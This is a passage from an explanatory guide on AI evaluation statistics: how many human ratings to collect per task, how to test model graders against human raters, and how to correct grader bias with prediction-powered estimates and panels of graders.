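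Suppose the ratings of a comment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. One system always predicts the true average rating, and another always predicts 0.1 above that average.

| Ratings per comment | Measured error of the perfect system | Measured error of the other system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.239 | 0.253 | 0.013 |
| 25 | 0.048 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

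With one rating per comment, even a perfect system seems to be wrong by 0.24, because a single rater usually differs from the average. Both systems therefore look bad, and the gap between them shrinks to only 0.013. Rating more comments would make the estimate of that gap more precise, but only collecting more ratings per comment would widen it.

A *win count*, by contrast, records only which system came closer to the human average on each comment. Homan and colleagues explain that if A has an error of 0.10 and B an error of 0.12, a new set of ratings might change A's error to 0.11, but A would still win. Extra ratings therefore change few of the results, and in the simulations, using more comments with fewer ratings of each worked better. However, win counts ignore the size of each win, and on real data Homan and colleagues found absolute error more sensitive than win counts.

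These results apply most directly to systems that predict people's ratings, such as a toxicity filter or a model grader. A score on a rubric benchmark is normally the mean rating of a system's own outputs, so the figure of 25 ratings doesn't apply there. Homan and colleagues suggest that their method could be adapted to such benchmarks by simulating only the ratings of each system's outputs, but this would require a different measure.

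The number of ratings an evaluator needs also depends on how they are analysed. Many significance tests first average each task's ratings, which discards information about how much raters disagreed. Homan and colleagues instead used a bootstrap that resamples the tasks and then the ratings within each task. In their simulations, it reached 90% power with less data than the standard tests.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the same group, covers categorical rather than numerical ratings. It again found that more ratings per task were usually better than more tasks. With more than ten ratings per task, 1,000 or fewer ratings in total could be enough to capture the range of people's answers. Adding ratings per task helped most with measures that compare the whole distribution of answers, not just the most common one.

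### What changes when raters judge many tasks

Both of these simulations treated the ratings of different tasks as independent, as if nobody rated more than one. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this assumption by resampling real ratings and tracking who gave them. In the toxicity dataset, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. The researchers compared an ideal system with one in which they randomly altered 30% of the responses.

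| Measure | Ratings needed, ignoring who gave them | Ratings needed, keeping batches together |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 500 | 1,000 |
| Win count | 500 | 2,500 |
| Accuracy against the most common human label | 500 | 2,500 |

An evaluator who ignored the batches would therefore collect far too few ratings. The exact multiples are uncertain because the researchers tested only a few budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 ratings. The fivefold increase in the table could be anything from about twofold to tenfold.

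The problem was worse when the systems were more alike. In the DICES safety data, the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations. When the researchers altered only 20% of the responses and kept track of the raters, they found a significant difference with 2,500 ratings using absolute error, but found none using accuracy even with 50,000 ratings, the most they tried.

Accounting for raters also raised the best number of ratings per task, *K*. With 30% of responses disturbed, the best *K* for absolute error rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data.

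Win counts did not favour more tasks on every dataset. The best *K* for win counts was 4 on the toxicity data but 100 on DICES. For accuracy, it was 1 on the toxicity data and 40 on DICES. The number of real raters per item may explain part of this difference. Each toxicity comment has only five real ratings, so a simulated study with 20 ratings per comment has to reuse them. When the researchers cut DICES down to five raters, its results became similar to those for toxicity.

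The recommendation of 100 ratings per conversation also needs caution. With that simulation's budget of 1,000 ratings, this would cover only ten conversations. That can work in a simulation where the worse system is a copy of an ideal one with random errors added, because it is never truly better on any conversation. Real chatbots have different strengths. If one handled medical questions more safely and the other political ones, the winner would depend on which ten conversations the evaluator chose. The simulations by Homan and colleagues create the worse system in a similar way, so both sets of simulations probably understate the value of additional tasks.

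### Choosing a design

Advice on how many tasks and raters to pay for conflicts mostly because studies differ in what they measure and how much each task costs. If an evaluator wants to rank systems by their mean scores and already has plenty of prompts, one rating per output works well, provided that there are enough different raters and each judges all the systems' outputs for a prompt. If experts have to write every task, a few ratings per output are better, because another rating costs much less than another task. A study of how closely a system predicts average opinion may need 25 or more ratings per output, even when tasks are free.

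A project can need more labels per item for evaluation than for training. Hakimi and colleagues collected one label for each of the 3,800 comments they used to train programs to detect hostility, where some wrong labels would do limited harm. They collected at least three for each of the 1,200 comments reserved for evaluation, because an error there would distort the score of every program they tested.

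## Using model graders to extend human ratings

A model can grade thousands of outputs for less than a specialist charges to grade a few, so models now do most of the scoring in many evaluations. Evaluators still need human ratings to test whether the model grades the kind of output being evaluated well, and to correct the scores if it is too generous or too harsh.

The choice of grader can change a result considerably. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had two models grade the same AI research reports on 931 criteria. OpenAI's research agent scored 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and 77% with Gemini 3 Flash. The graders gave the same verdict on 78.5% of the criteria (kappa 0.53). Google's agent came first with both graders, but its lead over OpenAI's was statistically significant only with Sonnet. Without human ratings of these reports, nobody can tell whether 62% or 77%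 is closer to the score experts would have given.

### Comparing the grader with one more rater

Evaluators usually test a model grader by measuring how often it matches a pooled human label, such as the majority vote. This rate is hard to interpret by itself because individual raters don't always match the majority either. If a grader matches the majority on 75% of outputs, the evaluator also needs to know how often an additional human rater would match the majority on the same outputs.

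*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* sets out a procedure for this comparison:

1. At least three people rate a random sample of 50 to 100 outputs, and the grader rates them too.
2. The evaluator sets one rater aside and counts, for each output, how many of the remaining raters the grader matches and how many the set-aside rater matches.
3. The rater's lead is the share of outputs on which the rater matches more of the others, minus the share on which the grader does.
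4. A significance test checks whether this lead is smaller than an allowance, ε (epsilon), which reflects how much cheaper the model is. The researchers set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 4 for every rater and corrects for the number of tests. The grader passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters.

Suppose that, on 100 outputs, each rater does better than the grader on 18, the grader does better on 10, and they tie on 72. The raters' lead is 0.08, with a standard error of 0.053. The grader passes if the raters are experts, because the lead is well below the allowance of 0.2, but fails if they are crowd workers, because the lead is too close to their allowance of 0.1. A pass therefore means that the grader is good enough for its price, even if it is somewhat worse than a person.

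The test requires the same few people to rate all the outputs, which is rare in large projects. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It randomly draws three human ratings of each output and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three with the model's rating and recalculates alpha. It repeats this on bootstrap samples of the outputs. The grader passes if the replacement raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repeats. For example, if alpha is 0.60 with three human ratings, it must stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

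Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, 11 of which the older tests could not handle. When prompted to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. With each model's best prompt, they passed in 95, but choosing the best of up to five prompts on the same data makes passing by luck more likely.

Whether a model passed depended mostly on the task. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset called Loneliness, where alpha was 0.90 among human raters and 0.61 in a mixed panel with the best model. The 0.61 overstates the model's own agreement with people, which was probably nearer 0.47, because one of the three pairs of ratings in the mixed panel is still between two people.

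One dataset, of small photographs, had correct labels separate from the human ratings, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test passed accurate graders. It passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. About 100 outputs were often enough to reach a decision. The test is unreliable when people hardly agree, because the permitted loss grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a grader that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

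### Graders that seem to beat people on disputed cases

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* explains how a model grader can appear to outperform people on the items they disagree about most. It uses earlier ratings of code and of programmers' notes about their changes, and groups the items by how much people agreed.

Six people rated how well each of 400 notes explained the reason for a change. On the 200 notes they disagreed on most, agreement (alpha) was 0.63 between GPT-4 and the median human rating, but only 0.40 among the people themselves. This comparison favored GPT-4, because a median of six ratings is less noisy than a single rating. When the researchers compared each person with the median of the other five, alpha rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

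Selecting disputed cases also gives a model grader a misleading advantage over human raters. On code summaries that all three raters had scored differently, GPT-4-turbo led the human raters by 0.43, even after the researchers held raters out. When they put one human rater in the model's place and used the other two to pick the disputed summaries, that rater also seemed to beat the others, by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for the other. Two raters will inevitably agree poorly on cases selected because they disagreed, so any other grader, human or model, looks good by comparison.

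Over all the items, people agreed more with one another than with the best original grader in each of nine comparisons, although one of the gaps could have been chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older graders. This doesn't necessarily mean the new models judge code poorly, because the researchers reused the old prompts. Alpha also penalises a grader that ranks everything correctly but scores every item a point too low, an error an evaluator could easily correct.

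### Checking one criterion at a time

Model graders do better on narrow criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 pairs, each consisting of an output and a criterion. The outputs were research reports and records of coding agents at work. Two groups of people labelled every pair, and the researchers rechecked the 9.6% on which the groups differed. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per pair.

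The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the share of "met" cases that a grader recognises and the share of "not met" cases.

| Outputs | Best grader | People |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 94.5% |
| Coding records | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) | 90.5% |

The best model graders seem to match people, but the human scores follow largely from how the researchers made the final labels. Two groups both counted as right when they gave the same yes-or-no label, even if they shared a mistake, and one counted as wrong when they differed. With 9.6% disagreement, their average raw accuracy therefore had to be 95.2%. The researchers had also removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, which a grader would probably struggle with most.

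Graders typically failed by accepting partial evidence or by adding requirements that weren't in the criterion. They also did worse when judging several criteria at once. With four or five criteria per request, every model tested lost accuracy on the coding records, often by more than ten points.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found the same effect with two older models. They gave the grader different versions of a rubric and compared its scores with existing human ratings. When GPT-4o answered yes-or-no questions about an output separately instead of together, its rank correlation with people rose from 0.17 to 0.46. However, splitting a judgement into questions did not always improve agreement. A single overall score from GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54, perhaps because the share of "yes"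 answers weights every question equally.

Adding examples and context to essay rubrics usually brought GPT-4o's scores closer to people's, but it sometimes moved Llama 3.1's further away. Peng and colleagues saw larger differences between models when they told the model graders to be strict. On a sample of the coding records, this instruction raised the accuracy of one Qwen model by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. A test result therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested. An evaluator who adjusts the prompt to fit a set of human ratings needs new human ratings for the final test.

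### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

Evaluators often treat the rate at which people agree with one another as the upper limit for a grader. On GDPval, for example, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, so by that standard the grader looks almost as good as possible.

A model grader can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. If three independent raters are each right 80% of the time, as in the earlier voting example, any two of them agree on only 68% of outputs. A grader that is always right would agree with each of them on 80% of outputs and with their majority on 89.6%. Model graders may already agree with people more often than people agree with each other. In 49 of the 71 passes that Omar and colleagues recorded, replacing a person with the model raised the panel's agreement.

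Agreement with a pooled label is highest for a grader that reproduces the label, including its mistakes. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* includes a proof that the grader with the best possible result is one that always predicts the majority vote, or the mean for numerical scores. In the example, a grader that always gave the majority label would match it on 100% of outputs but be right on 89.6%, while a perfect grader would match it on 89.6%. An evaluator who chose by agreement would therefore pick the worse grader, just as forced choices can favor a grader that breaks ties the way people do.

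Checking whether the human or the model grader is right when they disagree matters more as models improve, because more of the disagreements will be human mistakes. In ProfBench, specialists counted a grader's verdict about ylide formation as an error, although its chemistry was correct. Known-answer checks and blind comparisons of the reasons for each verdict, like those experts made for SciFact, can reveal such cases.

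### Correcting the grader's average

A model grader that makes systematic mistakes can still be useful if people rate a random sample of the same outputs. Suppose a system writes 2,000 replies to questions about medicines, and the grader marks 82% of them as meeting a criterion. People then rate 100 randomly chosen replies on the same criterion.

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
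| People: met | 68 | 2 | 70 |
| People: not met | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

In this sample the grader's pass rate is 10 points too high, so the evaluator subtracts 10 points from its result for all the replies:

estimate = grader's mean over all outputs + mean of (human − grader) over the rated sample

= 82% + (70% − 80%) = 72%

In a random sample, the grader's mean will on average equal its mean over all the outputs. These two means cancel out, and what remains is the mean that people would have given. This is true however bad the grader is, although a bad grader makes the estimate less precise. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits the method, *prediction-powered inference*, to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. A 2024 follow-up added a weight, λ (lambda), for how much to rely on the grader:

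estimate = human mean in sample + λ × (grader's mean over all outputs − grader's mean in sample)

With λ = 1, this is the first formula. With λ = 0, it ignores the grader. To find the best weight, let σ_H and σ_G be the standard deviations of the human and grader scores, ρ their correlation and *n* the number of outputs that people rated. If the grader has marked a very large number of outputs, its overall mean is practically fixed, and the variance of the estimate is:

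(σ_H² − 2λρσ_Hσ_G + λ²σ_G²) ÷ n

This variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_H/σ_G, where it equals σ_H²(1 − ρ²)/n. Human ratings alone would give a variance of σ_H²/n, so *n* human ratings combined with the grader give the same variance as n/(1 − ρ²) human ratings alone.

| Correlation | What 100 human ratings are worth with the best weight | With λ = 1 and equal standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 71 |
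| 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 500 |

The last column shows that relying fully on the grader is worse than ignoring it if the correlation is below 0.5. In the example, the correlation is 0.65 and the best weight is 0.75. With that weight, the estimate becomes 71.5% and its standard error falls from 4.6 points to 3.5. Without the grader, it would take about 169 human ratings to get the same standard error.

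The correction assumes that people rate a random sample of outputs, or one in which the evaluator knows each output's chance of selection and weights the ratings accordingly. If they rate only the outputs that were difficult for the grader, the correction will usually be too large. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* notes that most of these methods also assume a sampling plan that does not change in response to earlier ratings.

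The outputs that humans rate must come from the same mix of tasks and systems as the rest. A grader might score one system 10 points too high because of its style and score another accurately, so a correction measured on one system may be wrong for the next. The method estimates the score that human raters would give, so if all the raters misread a criterion that the grader applies correctly, the correction introduces their error into the estimate.

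### How many human ratings to keep

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses a closely related estimator to plan a study in advance. Suppose an evaluator wants the precision of *n\** human ratings and has a grader mark *N* outputs. The number that people need to rate is:

n = (1 − ρ²) ÷ (1/n\* − ρ²/N)

With *n\** = 200, ρ² = 0.70 and 2,000 machine-graded outputs, people have to rate 65. With 400 machine-graded outputs, they have to rate about 92. However many outputs the model grades, the number people have to rate never falls below n\* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. Most of the saving therefore comes from the first few thousand machine-graded outputs.

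An evaluator has to guess ρ² from a pilot study, and a guess that is too high leads to collecting too few ratings. If ρ² turned out to be 0.40, the 65 ratings would give the precision of about 106 ratings instead of 200. The estimate would still be unbiased, but its margin of error would be about 37% wider than planned.

Kim also considers having people rate more outputs of the kinds on which the grader is less reliable. With 500 outputs on which ρ² is 0.8 and 500 on which it is 0.3, the best plan is to rate 33 of the first group and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. Rating the same share of each group would take about 101 ratings. The largest saving in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%, and when the two values of ρ² were 0.6 and 0.3 it was barely 2%. Random sampling is simpler and usually requires only slightly more ratings.

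On many tasks, no grader can reach a ρ² of 0.70, because human ratings are noisy. Even a grader that always gave an output's true score could not predict how one rater would deviate from it. The highest possible ρ² for single ratings is therefore the intraclass correlation. This was between 0.09 and 0.30 for the three psychiatrists who rated replies about mental health, so a model grader could make 100 of their ratings as informative as 110 to 143 at most. Model graders save the least human work where people disagree the most, unless several people rate each output and the evaluator averages their ratings.

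The other limit is the supply of tasks. Kim's formula treats additional outputs as almost free, which is reasonable for a chatbot with millions of users. But a benchmark with 100 expert-written tasks has nothing more for the grader to mark. According to the budget formula for tasks and ratings, the cost of writing new tasks would quickly exceed the saving.

### Why many graders are worth few independent votes

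Evaluators sometimes use a panel of models in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. This works only if the models make different mistakes. If *n* graders have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation *r* between pairs, the variance of their average error is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. An average of *m* independent graders would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent graders that the panel is worth:

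m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/r. With a correlation of 0.4, no panel can be worth more than 2.5 independent graders.

The measured correlations are about that high. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt had an average error correlation of 0.36, so together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from another company helps more than adding another prompt. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine graders were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

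*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a panel of 32 models on three sets of questions about language, each answered by 100 people. When there was one right answer, the panel was worth about two independent votes. When the aim was to reproduce how human opinion divided, it did as well as about 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, and doubling it to 64 models would add at most 0.12 of a person.

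Choosing panel members for variety can help a little. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members. The best replacements raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, even though the new models were individually less accurate than the ones they replaced. The researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller.

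Even a small overlap in graders' errors can be more than independent graders would produce. Peng and colleagues report that the errors of three leading graders overlapped by 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. If overlap means the share of two graders' combined errors that both made, independent graders with the same error rates would overlap by only about 4% and 7%.

Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. Peng and colleagues found that nearly all the improvement came within three to five votes, because further votes only repeat the model's consistent mistakes. An evaluator can still use a panel's average as the grader's score in the prediction-powered estimate. A random sample of human ratings then corrects a bias that all the models share, which adding more models cannot do.
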